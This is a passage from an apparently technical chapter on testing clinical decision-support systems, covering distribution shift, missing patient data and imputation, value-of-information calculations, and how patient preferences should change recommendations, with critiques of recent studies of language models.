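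The 0.6 guide makes this worse. If two groups each start as half of the patients, an s-value of 0.6 corresponds to one of them shrinking to about 4.5%. By that standard, the treatment in the example would count as fragile whenever the harm in group B exceeded about 0.09, even with a benefit of 2 in group A. Gupta and Rothenhäusler say that any cut-off should depend on the shifts one expects, and they see the s-value mainly as a way to rank conclusions by stability.

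Real differences between hospitals provide a better benchmark. If group A's share ranges from 45% to 55% across the hospitals that might use the system, the divergence from an even split is at most 0.005, less than a tenth of what it takes to erase the benefit. The average benefit stays between 0.35 and 0.65, so the advice is safe for those hospitals despite an s-value of 0.94. An evaluator can also describe the worst-case population to clinicians, using details such as its average age and share of smokers, and ask whether they know of a clinic like it.

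A reassuring result can also be misleading, because measures that only reweight existing patients cannot represent a patient unlike any in the original data. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States, missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic completely, and reweighting data from ordinary winters would not have revealed this weakness. The group version of the s-value also does not account for concept shift. If the benefit in group A fell from 2 to 0.9, perhaps because patients now receive another effective drug, the average benefit would drop to −0.05 even if the mix of patients stayed the same.

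## Removing information from the patient record

Clinicians often have to decide before every result is in, so decision-support systems often work from partial records. To test how missing information affects a recommendation, an evaluator deletes one or more items from a complete case and compares the recommendations from before and after. The deletion doesn't change the patient, but it can change the best available advice, so a changed recommendation is not necessarily an error.

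### Why information is missing

Whether a measurement reaches a routine record often depends on the patient's needs and the clinician's judgement, as Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) note in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*. Information can also be missing because an unconscious patient can't list their medicines or a laboratory loses a batch of samples. People who describe their own case to a chatbot leave things out too. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of such conversations, one user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on.

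Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Blood lactate, for example, is high in some seriously ill patients. If lactate results are missing because tubes broke, they are missing completely at random, since breakage has nothing to do with the patient. If a hospital tests everyone over 65 but only half of younger patients, results are missing at random, a confusing name that means the gaps depend only on information in the record, here the patient's age. Tested and untested patients of the same age then have similar lactate levels. If doctors order the test when a patient looks unwell but don't record that impression, results are missing not at random. Untested patients then tend to have lower lactate than tested patients whose records otherwise look the same.

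The missingness mechanism can differ between development and use even when the gaps have the same cause. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes gaps that depend on the outcome. The values are missing at random for developers, who can allow for the outcome because they know it from old records, but missing not at random in a clinic, where the outcome is not yet known.

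### Why deleting values at random is too easy

Deleting test results at random imitates results lost by accident, such as when a sample tube breaks, but not tests that doctors chose not to order. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have high lactate, and doctors test 80% of those 200 but only 25% of the rest. They test 360 patients, and 44% of the results are high. Of the 640 untested patients, only 6% have high lactate. If an evaluator deletes results at random from the tested patients, about 44% of the deleted values will be high. A system that fills every gap with a typical tested value would do well in that experiment but overestimate the risk of most patients who were never tested.

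A better method is to reproduce the patterns of missing data at the site where the system will run. The evaluator takes recent records from that site, notes which items are missing together and for what kinds of patient, and then removes from each complete test case the items missing from a similar patient's record.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) reports how often three items were missing from the records of 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux: mental status, blood clotting disorders and low blood oxygen. If the items had gone missing independently at their overall rates, about 424 patients would have had all three recorded and about 36 would have been missing exactly two. The actual numbers were 424 and 36, so deleting items at random at those rates would have reproduced the combinations almost perfectly.

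Removing values from the record would not have reproduced the link between missing data and injury. The oxygen item was missing for 32.7% of patients with severe trauma and 13.7% of the others. From the published counts, 40% of patients with no recorded oxygen value had severe trauma, compared with 18% of those with one. Whether oxygen was recorded predicted severe trauma better than whether the recorded value was low or normal, which made almost no difference.

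It is also hard to guess whether values are missing more often for patients in better or worse condition. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the oxygen reading when a patient does not look badly hurt, but in their data the reading was missing more often for badly hurt patients.

Copying a site's gaps doesn't solve the problem of values that are missing not at random. In the lactate example, every complete test case comes from a tested patient, and tested patients have high lactate more often than untested ones. A hospital could test everybody for a few weeks to learn what the missing values usually are. Otherwise, the evaluator can vary the assumed missingness mechanism until the decision changes. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (2025) does this for a public-health decision about lead exposure among children in North Carolina. The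 analysis favoured intervening if the values were missing at random. Under two other assumed mechanisms, a large enough departure from that assumption reversed the decision. The researchers thought departures of that size were realistic and advised against having confidence in the original decision.

### What a system can do with a gap

How a system handles missing data can matter a lot for the patient at 12% risk. Suppose the record lacks one test, which has a 0.3 probability of being positive. A positive result would raise the risk to 26% and a negative result would lower it to 6%, so the average is 0.3 × 26% + 0.7 × 6% = 12%. The decision threshold is still 10%.

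| How the system handles the gap | Estimated risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the most common result, negative | 6% | Do not treat |
| Fills in the average result, 0.3 of a positive | 9.6% | Do not treat |
| Fills in many results, 30% of them positive, and averages the estimates | 12% | Treat |
| Uses a model built only from patients without the test | 8% | Do not treat |
| Uses a missing-value flag | About 8% | Do not treat |
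| Abstains | None | Asks for the test |

Imputation means filling in a missing value. Using the average result gives a risk of 9.6% instead of 12% because a logistic model adds up its predictors on the log-odds scale, where the halfway point between two risks is not their average. Regression imputation, a more refined version, fills in a single value predicted from the rest of the patient's record.

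Multiple imputation fills in many plausible values for each missing one. It gets the right answer here, but a system that drew only five values would draw five negatives about one time in six and recommend against treatment. A conventional risk model could therefore give different recommendations when run repeatedly on the same record. Multiple imputation is also hard to use at the bedside because, as Sisk and colleagues explain, it generally requires access to the data used to develop the model, whereas regression imputation needs only a stored equation.

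The 8% in the table is the share of otherwise similar untested patients who have the condition, assuming that doctors at this clinic skip the test when patients look well. If doctors instead skipped it when patients were too ill to be tested, the share could be above 12%. Training a separate model for each combination of missing items can account for either habit, but ten items that might be missing require 1,024 models, many with hardly any patients to train on.

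A missing-value flag is an extra yes-or-no predictor that records whether a value is missing. Using flags requires only one model but is less flexible than using several. In simulations of 864 combinations of settings, Sisk and colleagues found that flags improved predictions in some cases but made them worse when whether a value was missing depended on the outcome.

Catoire and colleagues compared three of these methods on their trauma patients using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). Separate models for each pattern of missing data scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with flags 0.299. About 22% of the patients had severe trauma, so predicting 22% for everybody would score 0.170. The separate models were barely better than that, and the other two methods were much worse. Multiple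 imputation also did badly on patients with nothing missing, so the differences in score probably reflect how those models were fitted more than how well each method handles missing data.

### Using one method in development and another in the clinic

Developers and clinics often handle missing data differently. QRISK3, a British model that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, can give an estimate when items such as cholesterol are missing. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers filled in missing data using multiple imputation that drew on the patients' outcomes, which suits a model intended for complete records. When used in clinics, the model substitutes mean or most common values.

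The mismatch matters because predictors are often correlated. Suppose heavier patients tend to have higher cholesterol. A model developed with multiple imputation divides the risk between weight and cholesterol. If the clinic enters average cholesterol for a heavy patient, the estimate leaves out the extra risk from the patient's actual cholesterol, which is probably above average. A model developed with averages in place of missing values would have attributed more of the risk to weight, which partly compensates for this.

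Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 scenarios, each with 200,000 patients and two predictors, one of which was missing for 10% to 50% of patients. When the clinic using the model required complete records, the best choice overall was to develop and validate the model with complete data or with multiple imputation that included the outcome. When the clinic allowed missing values, the safest choice was to develop and validate the model using the clinic's own method of handling them. The bias in a validation study depended mainly on how that study filled in missing values, and much less on how the developers had handled them. A hospital checking QRISK3 should therefore fill in missing values the way its software will, even though the developers used a different method.

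Part of this is true by definition, because the researchers measured validation bias against performance under the clinic's method. But the simulation does show that mismatches cause real harm, especially to calibration. It also shows that when whether a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, no method of filling the gaps gave an unbiased estimate of how a model would perform on complete records.

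Another analysis covered 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 18% of whom had no recorded measurement of how well their lungs transfer gas. Filling in the missing values by multiple imputation or regression imputation gave similar results, but using average values gave quite different ones. The registry had already removed any variable missing for more than 20% of patients, so differences could be larger in ordinary records.

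None of these results shows how often recommendations changed. To measure this for QRISK3, a hospital could take patients with a recorded cholesterol value, delete the value, let the software fill it in, and count how many recommendations change at the hospital's own treatment threshold.

### When a selective test becomes routine

A system that uses missing values as information depends on testing habits staying the same. Catoire and colleagues distinguish the risk given only the recorded values from the risk given both those values and which items staff recorded. The two risks differ whenever a missing value carries information. In their example, people with a severe brain injury may be unable to say whether they take blood thinners, so a missing answer suggests that such an injury is more likely.

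Suppose doctors at a clinic see 1,000 patients and test only the 300 who look ill. The condition is present in 12% of the 200 patients with a normal result, 30% of the 100 with an abnormal result, and 4% of the 700 who weren't tested. A model that uses missing results as information estimates a risk of 12% for patients with a normal result and 4% for untested patients. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the model correctly recommends treating the patients with normal results and not treating the untested ones.

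The clinic then starts testing everyone. Of the 700 patients who would once have gone untested, 600 get a normal result, and only 3% of those 600 have the condition. The model estimates their probability of having it at 12% and recommends treatment, so a normal result changes the recommendation from "do not treat" to "treat". With B = 9 and H = 1, the regret is 0.70 per patient, or 420 in total.

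A model based on the values alone would give everyone with a normal result a probability of 5.25% and recommend against treatment. Under the old testing habits, it would have done worse than a model that also used the gaps, because it would have left the 200 ill-looking patients untreated at a regret of 0.20 each, or 40 in total. In this example, using the gaps reduces regret by 40 per 1,000 patients while testing habits last, but increases it by far more once they change.

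The clinic could not have calculated the 5.25% from its old records, however, because 600 of the 800 normal results did not exist yet. Catoire and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Developers can estimate risk from the values and gaps together, whatever caused the gaps, but estimating it from the values alone takes stronger assumptions. A model that uses the gaps is therefore easier to build but more vulnerable to a change in practice.

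Catoire and colleagues call such a change "missingness shift" but did not measure its effects. An evaluator could measure them by running the model twice on the newly tested patients, once with their results and once with the results deleted. If including normal results raises the estimates, the model probably still treats an order for the test as a sign of illness.

### The completion test

Some missing items in a patient record don't affect the recommendation. The completion test identifies them by entering every plausible value for an item and computing the recommendation for each. If all the recommendations agree, the system can advise without the item.

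They do not agree for the patient at 12%. A positive result leads to treatment and a negative one does not. The system recommends treatment from the partial record, yet in 70% of such cases the full record would say do not treat. The remaining 30% is the same-decision probability, which *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes as a guide to whether to stop collecting evidence. If e is the evidence so far and x a possible value of the missing item,

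same-decision probability = sum of P(x | e) over every x that leaves the recommendation unchanged

It would be easy to conclude that the system should not recommend treatment to this patient. But the two kinds of patient hidden behind the gap do not have equally much at stake:

- At 26%, treating is worth 0.26 × 9 − 0.74 × 1 = 1.60.
- At 6%, treating is worth 0.06 × 9 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.40.

The average is 0.3 × 1.60 − 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.20, which is positive, so treating is the best advice until the result arrives. In a deletion test, a faultless system would change its recommendation for 70% of such patients. All of these changes would be warranted, so counting them as errors would penalize good advice.

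When several items are missing, the test has to cover combinations, because checking items one at a time can miss their joint effect. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives an example with two missing items and a threshold of 50%. Learning either item alone could raise the probability to 44% at most, but certain values of both together raised it above 50%.

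The probabilities also have to apply to patients who lack the item. If only 6% of untested patients like this one would test positive, their average risk is 7.2%, and the right recommendation without the test is not to treat. An evaluator who used the 30% figure from tested patients would get both the recommendation and the value of the test wrong.

### When a system should ask instead of advise

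Asking for a test makes sense when the result is worth more than it costs to get. Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, applies a standard formula for the value of information to laboratory tests:

value of testing = expected value of the best action after each result − value of the best action now − cost of the test

If the missing result were available, the system would recommend treatment only when it was positive, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 1.60 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.48. Without the result, the best action is to treat everybody, which has an expected value of 0.20. The result is therefore worth 0.28 in units of H, or 28% of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. The system should recommend the test if its expense, discomfort and delay together amount to less than that.

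Allenbrand, who works for the testing company Quest Diagnostics, also proves that a test has no value if the same action is best after every result. In a completion test, this is the case when all the recommendations agree.

In an emergency, the main drawback of testing may be the delay. If waiting for the test result reduced the benefit of treatment from 9 to below about 5.4, treating at once would be better than testing first.

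The same test is useful only over a certain range of risk. Its results at 12% risk imply that it detects 65% of patients with the condition and wrongly flags about 25% of those without it. If it cost nothing, it would be worth doing for patients whose risk is between about 4% and 19%. At a cost of 0.10, the range shrinks to about 6% to 17%. These limits are Pauker and Kassirer's lower and upper thresholds for testing.

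The same-decision probability alone is a poor guide to when to order a missing test. Consider another patient at 12% whose missing test would put the risk at 9.5% with probability 0.9 and at 34.5% otherwise. The full record would reverse the advice 90% of the time, more often than for the first patient. But treating someone at 9.5% loses only 0.05, so the test is worth 0.045, about a sixth as much as the first patient's. A system that ordered tests whenever a reversal was likely would order many that bring little benefit.

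### What deletion experiments have measured

Some experiments delete data but don't measure whether decisions change. In *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the values completely at random from the records of 568 patients with blood in their urine. They measured each method's accuracy in detecting bladder cancer and whether it kept ranking the same predictors as most important. With 30% of values deleted, their method, CACTUS, kept nine of its original top ten predictors, while LightGBM, a widely used alternative, kept six. A stable ranking may make a model easier to trust, but it doesn't show that patients would have received the same recommendation.

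*ClinDet-Bench* (2026), by Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, measures decisions and comes close to a completion test for language models. It uses 16 clinical scoring systems, such as CHADS₂, which assigns points for stroke risk factors and treats a total of 2 or more as high risk. A patient aged 80 with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so they are high risk even if the record doesn't show whether they have diabetes. If high blood pressure is the only known factor, the patient has 1 point and the classification depends on whether they have diabetes. The models had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine", and Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores it could explain correctly. The table gives the range of accuracy across eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

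| Instruction to the model | Complete record | Gap could not change the answer | Gap could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 93–100% | 80–100% | 11–64% |
| Reason step by step | 96–100% | 79–100% | 36–73% |
| Reason, and choose "unable to determine" if uncertain | 96–100% | 62–100% | 43–86% |

When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item. Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. Llama 4 Maverick fits that pattern. The cautious instruction brought its accuracy to 86% when the missing item mattered, but lowered it from 81% to 62% when the item did not matter. Gemini 3 Pro, however, rose from 43% to 67% when the item mattered and stayed at 100% when it did not. The exact figures are rough, with only about 30 cases per model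 in each column, but "inevitably" seems too strong.

One can also recognise that a score is undetermined without knowing what to do. The patient at 12% should receive treatment if the test is unavailable, even though its result could reverse that advice.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence without telling them how much was hidden. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had 75% of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had 25% of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it.

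Those last requests could not be fulfilled, but they were not necessarily mistakes, since a complete synthetic record may still contain too little information for a safe diagnosis. Yang and Wu also tested whether the information Qwen requested was useful. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it chose and 57% of the time after receiving a randomly chosen item. Yang and Wu call this difference inconclusive, and the items Qwen chose did not reliably make its diagnoses more accurate.

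Other experiments withhold part of a patient's account. In the 1,000 simulated headache consultations described in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message, and some models still gave confident, definitive answers. AI judges and human raters disagreed about how often this counted as a failure. Some of the answers gave conditional advice with warnings about when to seek help, which a clinician might accept.

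*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses a small set of invented cases to test separately whether models ask for missing information and whether they respond to it once they have it. When a patient reported vomiting, the models did not reliably ask about diabetes or insulin, even with an instruction meant to improve their questions. Once the patient mentioned skipping insulin, every model recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice. The models' final advice was usually cautious even when their questions fell short, so the cases do not show that such assistants usually miss emergencies.

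An evaluator can also run the completion test on a language model, without using any probabilities. The model answers the case several times with the item missing and several times with each plausible value written in. One version should explicitly state "no diabetes", because a model may treat a missing diagnosis as a no. If the advice differs between the completed versions, the evaluator can check whether the model asked for the item when it was missing, or at least made its advice conditional on it.

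## Changing the patient's preferences

Two patients with the same condition, test results and risk can need different advice because one of them minds side effects more. Their decision is preference-sensitive, meaning the medical facts leave at least two reasonable options and the right choice depends on what the patient cares about. An evaluator tests how a system handles such decisions by changing only the patient's preferences and checking whether the recommendation changes when it should.

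Many clinical decisions depend little on the patient's preferences. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to collect clinical dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 draft cases they reviewed, and one common reason was that the answer depended mainly on clinical evidence. Such cases can still serve as controls in a stability test, because an ordinary difference in preferences should not change the advice.

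### Turning preferences into weights

The standard gamble measures how bad a state of health is by the risk of death someone would accept to escape it. Quinlan, O’Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, used it with 35 women in Dublin. A computer program described a state of health and offered each woman a choice between staying in it and taking a gamble that would bring either perfect health or death. The program varied the odds to find the highest risk of death she would accept, and her utility for that state was 1 minus that risk.

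Suppose a patient would accept a 10% risk of death to avoid having the condition untreated, and a 1% risk to avoid being on treatment, whether or not she has the condition. Her utilities are 0.90 for the untreated condition, 0.99 for treatment and 1 for being healthy without treatment. The benefit B is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 and the harm H is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so her decision threshold is 10%. If she answers 2% instead of 1% for treatment, B becomes 0.08, H becomes 0.02 and the threshold rises to 20%. At 12% risk, this one-percentage-point difference changes the advice from treatment to no treatment.

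Discrete choice experiments avoid questions about death. People choose between pairs of options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design to ask members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Their model assumes that

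ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value) over all features

where the features include years on the waiting list and years of life gained. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature a person would give up for another. The method takes many choices to work, and participants in this study made 60 in each session.

Ranking is easier for patients but reveals less. A patient who ranks avoiding the disease above avoiding side effects has said only that B is larger than H, so the threshold could be anywhere below 50%. If the patient's risk is 12%, the ranking doesn't settle the advice, because the threshold could be above or below that risk.

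Ratings have a similar weakness when a system reduces them to categories. *Assessing TDApp* (Baykova, Raya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Clinicians and patients (or their parents) rate 18 treatment goals from 1 to 9, and the system treats any goal rated 7 or higher as critical. It favours a drug that, compared with placebo, improves most of the critical benefits without increasing any critical risk or causing more patients to stop treatment. Raising a goal's rating from 6 to 7 can change the recommendation, but raising it from 7 to 9 cannot, so an evaluator should move ratings across the cut-off.

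Recommendations also changed with how the system combined patients' and clinicians' ratings, even when patients' preferences stayed the same. In a study of 32 patients, 50% got at least one favourable recommendation when the system used every goal that either the patient or the clinician considered critical. When the researchers reanalysed the data using only the goals that both considered critical, 75% did.

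Researchers can also infer weights from what clinicians do. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) found that clinicians in two Quebec hospitals recorded patients' wishes about resuscitation in 2,599 stays of patients who died within a year and 5,049 stays of patients who did not. They concluded that the clinicians acted as if missing a dying patient was 1.9 times as harmful as having an unnecessary discussion.

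The true ratio is probably higher. If clinicians start with the sickest patients and stop when another discussion no longer seems worthwhile, the last discussions are less productive than the average one. The ratio also reflects clinicians' limited time, and patients, who lose little from such a conversation, might put it much higher.

### The switching point

Once a preference has a number, the simplest test is to change it until the recommendation changes. For the treatment rule, the advice switches from treating to waiting when the patient counts harm more than

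pB / [(1 − p)H]

times as much as the standard weights do. With B = 9 and H = 1, the patient at 12% risk switches at 1.08/0.88, or 1.23 times. At 40% risk, the switch comes only at 3.6/0.6, or 6 times.

| Estimated risk | Advice with standard weights | Harm weight at which the advice switches |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Do not treat | 0.78 times |
| 10.5% | Treat | 1.06 times |
| 12% | Treat | 1.23 times |
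| 20% | Treat | 2.25 times |
| 40% | Treat | 6 times |

An evaluator can run the system with harm weights just below and just above the expected switching point. When harm counts 1.5 times as much, the recommendation should change to "do not treat" for the patient at 12% but remain "treat" for the patient at 40%. A program that recommended against treatment whenever a patient mentioned side effects would be right for the first patient but wrong for the second.

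With more than two actions, a weight can have several switching points. *Optimal management of adults with pharyngitis* (Singh, Dolan and Centor, 2006) analysed five ways of managing a sore throat, from no test and no treatment to antibiotics for everyone. The main question was whether the patient had a streptococcal infection. The study grouped patients by the Centor score, which counts how many of four signs of streptococcal infection are present, and judged each strategy on four criteria: shortening the illness, preventing complications, avoiding side effects, and using antibiotics neither too much nor too little.

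They used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds weights from comparisons between two criteria at a time. If someone considers one criterion three times as important as the other, the weights are 75% and 25%. The method also checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, a person who rates A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, should rate A about six times as important as C.

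Singh and colleagues started with equal weights for almost everything. Across the four patient groups, there were 28 priorities they could vary, and varying 14 of them changed the preferred strategy. The balance between overusing and underusing antibiotics mattered most, and was the only one that affected all four groups. For patients with a Centor score of 3, the results were:

| Weight on avoiding overuse | Preferred strategy |
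|---|---|
| 0 to 26.4% | Antibiotics for everyone, without testing |
| 26.5% to 56.5% | Rapid test, then a throat culture if it is negative |
| Above 56.5% | No test and no treatment |

The starting weight of 50% is much closer to the upper switching point than to the lower one. Avoiding underuse counts 2.8 times as much as avoiding overuse at the lower point (26.4%), while avoiding overuse counts only 1.3 times as much as avoiding underuse at the upper point (56.5%). A clinician who worries slightly more about antibiotic resistance than about spreading infection would therefore go from two tests to none.

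The count of 14 overstates how fragile the decision is for patients, because many of the strategies were nearly tied. Singh and colleagues treated one option as significantly better only if its overall score was at least 1.1 times as high as another's. For a Centor score of 3, the preferred strategy scored 1.02 times as high as a culture alone and 1.04 times as high as doing nothing, so by their standard, switching between those options makes little difference. The researchers also set the starting weights themselves, so the analysis shows how much preferences matter but not what patients want.

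### Varying two weights and counting the results

Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that alter the advice. Suppose the patient at 12% gives harm 20% more weight than usual. The net value of treating is then 1.08 − 1.056 = 0.024, so treatment is still slightly better. If the patient instead gives the benefit 10% less weight, the net value is 0.972 − 0.88 = 0.092, and treatment is still better. With both changes, the net value is 0.972 − 1.056 = −0.084, and the advice should be to wait.

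A two-way test tries every combination of two quantities on a grid and marks the best action in each square. One of the quantities can be a practical limit instead of a preference. Taseen and Ethier varied the share of admissions that would trigger an alert and the relative harm of two errors, missing a patient and holding an unnecessary discussion. On the medical wards of one hospital, usual care was best if alerts covered about 15% of admissions and both errors were equally harmful. Their best prediction model did better than usual care if alerts covered only about 11%, or if three missed patients counted as much as five unnecessary discussions. The other three models were not the best choice anywhere on the grid.

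An evaluator can summarise a test of changing preferences as the share of plausible weightings that keep the original recommendation. That share depends heavily on which weightings count as plausible. For a sore throat with a Centor score of 3, the original recommendation holds across only 30% of the full range of weights on avoiding overuse. If nobody would realistically set that weight below 30% or above 70%, it holds across 66% of the remaining range.

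The share of weightings that keep the same advice also depends on how common each weight is. Suppose patients count harm between half and twice as much as the standard weights do. If every value in that range is equally common, 48% of weightings keep the advice to treat the patient at 12%. If the values are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many patients fall between half and one as between one and two, the share is 65%. For the patient at 40%, the share is 100% under both spreads. An evaluator who reports such a share should state the range and spread of the weights, and preferably take both from real patients.

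### Thirty-five women and a breast-clinic referral

Quinlan and colleagues examined whether a woman with a breast symptom and a low risk of cancer should go straight to a specialist clinic or first wait a few weeks under her own doctor's care. They took the preference weights from interviews with women who had no symptoms. Each woman valued 11 possible outcomes using the standard gamble. The researchers combined her values with the probability of each outcome to find which option had the higher expected utility for her. The probabilities were the same for everyone, so any difference in advice came from the women's preferences.

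Based on their answers, waiting was the better option for 25 of the 35 women (71%). The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, about 55% to 84%. (The published interval, "19% to 30%", doesn't contain 71% and probably gives numbers of women.) A system that advised every such woman to accept a referral would contradict the answers of most of this group.

The result depended even more on the assumed probability of cancer among women who waited and then returned because their symptoms had not cleared up. Of the women who waited, 34% would return for this reason. The researchers found no published figure for how many of them would have cancer, so they relied on clinical experience and assumed 10%. Waiting was better for 31 women when they lowered this figure to 5%, but for only 10 when they raised it to 18%.

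The higher figure, 18%, may well be more realistic. With the original 10%, doctors find cancer in 3.4% of women who wait (34% × 10%), compared with 6% of women who go straight to the clinic. Waiting doesn't prevent cancer, so the model appears to leave out many cancers in women whose symptoms clear up. With 18%, the total is about 6% for both options, and most of the women then do better with a referral.

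The researchers also varied the chances of cancer after waiting and after referral together. More than half of the women still did better by waiting when cancer was 2.25 times as likely among those who returned as after referral, but it would have to be about 2.9 times as likely for the two options to lead to the same number of cancers. The study shows convincingly that women with the same risks can need different advice, but it is weak evidence that most should wait. An evaluator who tests preferences should also vary the less certain probabilities, or a modelling error may be mistaken for a patient preference.

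### Telling a language model what the patient wants

Patients usually describe their preferences in words, and language models can take those descriptions directly as input. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether they change the models' recommendations. It used two short cases based on notes about patients in Medicaid, the United States health programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

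Each case came in 13 versions. One stated no preferences, and the other 12 each added one sentence in the patient's voice. These 12 sentences formed six opposing pairs, covering involvement in the decision, quality versus length of life, willingness to take risks, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. In the pair about risk, the patient either accepts higher risks for a chance of a better outcome or wants the safest option even if it helps less.

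Four models answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials, four of which produced unreadable output. The models made a recommendation and scored its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu measured how far that score moved from the score for the version without preferences, divided by 4, the range of the scale. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided in advance which way the score should move. Basu did not expect the other four, about involvement and burden, to change it.

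| Model | Score without preferences | Mean shift, all 12 statements | Shifts in the expected direction | Mean shift where none was expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |

In every readable answer that included a preference, the models reported taking the patient's values into account, yet the average shift was only 0.13 to 0.27 of the scale. Basu sees a gap between the models' reports and their recommendations. But the instructions required the models to integrate any stated preferences, and the answer form had a true-or-false field for whether they had done so. An answer of "true" is therefore weak evidence that a preference affected anything, and a hospital shouldn't accept it as proof.

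Basu also describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't fit the study's own figures. The average shifts were 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, or 13% to 27%. These shifts are modest, but about four times as large as the percentages Basu gives.

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest shifts in the table and got every direction right, but it also moved more than twice as much as the others when no change was expected. When the patient asked to hear all the options before deciding, its score moved by 1.5 points on average, and the sensitivity measure counts that movement in its favour. Some of these unexpected shifts may be reasonable, since a patient who needs a simple plan might do better with less treatment. Others could be random, but there is no way to tell because each version was run only once.

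The scoring also penalises models for keeping a first recommendation that was already appropriate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave conservative advice before hearing any preferences, with a score of 2, so a patient who wanted less treatment could lower that score by only one point. All their directional failures were cases in which the score stayed the same, which was correct if the first recommendation already suited a cautious patient.

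The study is a small pilot, as Basu acknowledges, and nobody has checked the models' scores against clinicians' judgement. A score can also change without changing the recommended action, so these shifts do not show that the recommendations changed. Basu calls one effect statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.002 is above the study's cut-off of 0.00104.

Basu then tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. The number of correct directions rose from four to five out of eight when the model had to score each treatment against several criteria, and also when it had to describe its usual leanings first. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of the differences was statistically significant. The sixth change added another pass to check the recommendation, but it could not have helped because the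 result of the check was never used to revise the answer.

A larger study would also need more precise statements of preference. "I prefer fewer side effects" gives no weight, so evaluators cannot tell whether it should change the advice for a patient with a 12% or 40% risk. If a patient instead sets a threshold, accepting treatment only if the risk is at least 20%, the system should advise waiting at 12% and treatment at 40%. The evaluator can then count changes in the advice against a known answer.

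### Inferring a model's own priorities

A system given no patient preferences still has to weigh the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues built a test called ValuePrism to infer those weights from a model's choices. Each of its 50 dilemmas offers two options that serve different values from a set of four: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone affected). In one case, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want intensive care to continue, and the doctor must either continue it or switch to comfort care.

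Physicians reviewed labels that say whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting one option's labels from the other's gives a difference D for each value. The researchers then fit a logistic model to all the choices:

ln [P(option 1) / P(option 2)] = w_A D_A + w_B D_B + w_N D_N + w_J D_J

A decision-maker who keeps choosing the option that favours autonomy, even when it violates other values, gets a high autonomy weight, w_A. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for autonomy, 0.2 for beneficence and 0 for the others. If option 1 promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while option 2 does the reverse, the differences between the options are +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. The weighted sum is 0.6, so this decision-maker would choose option 1 about 65% of the time.

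The researchers turn the weights into shares that add up to 100% by dividing each by 0.262, raising e to the result, and dividing by the total. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers. In the example, autonomy gets 62%, beneficence 20% and the other two 9% each. The shares look more lopsided than the choices, so a share of 62% doesn't mean the person follows the patient's wishes 62% of the time.

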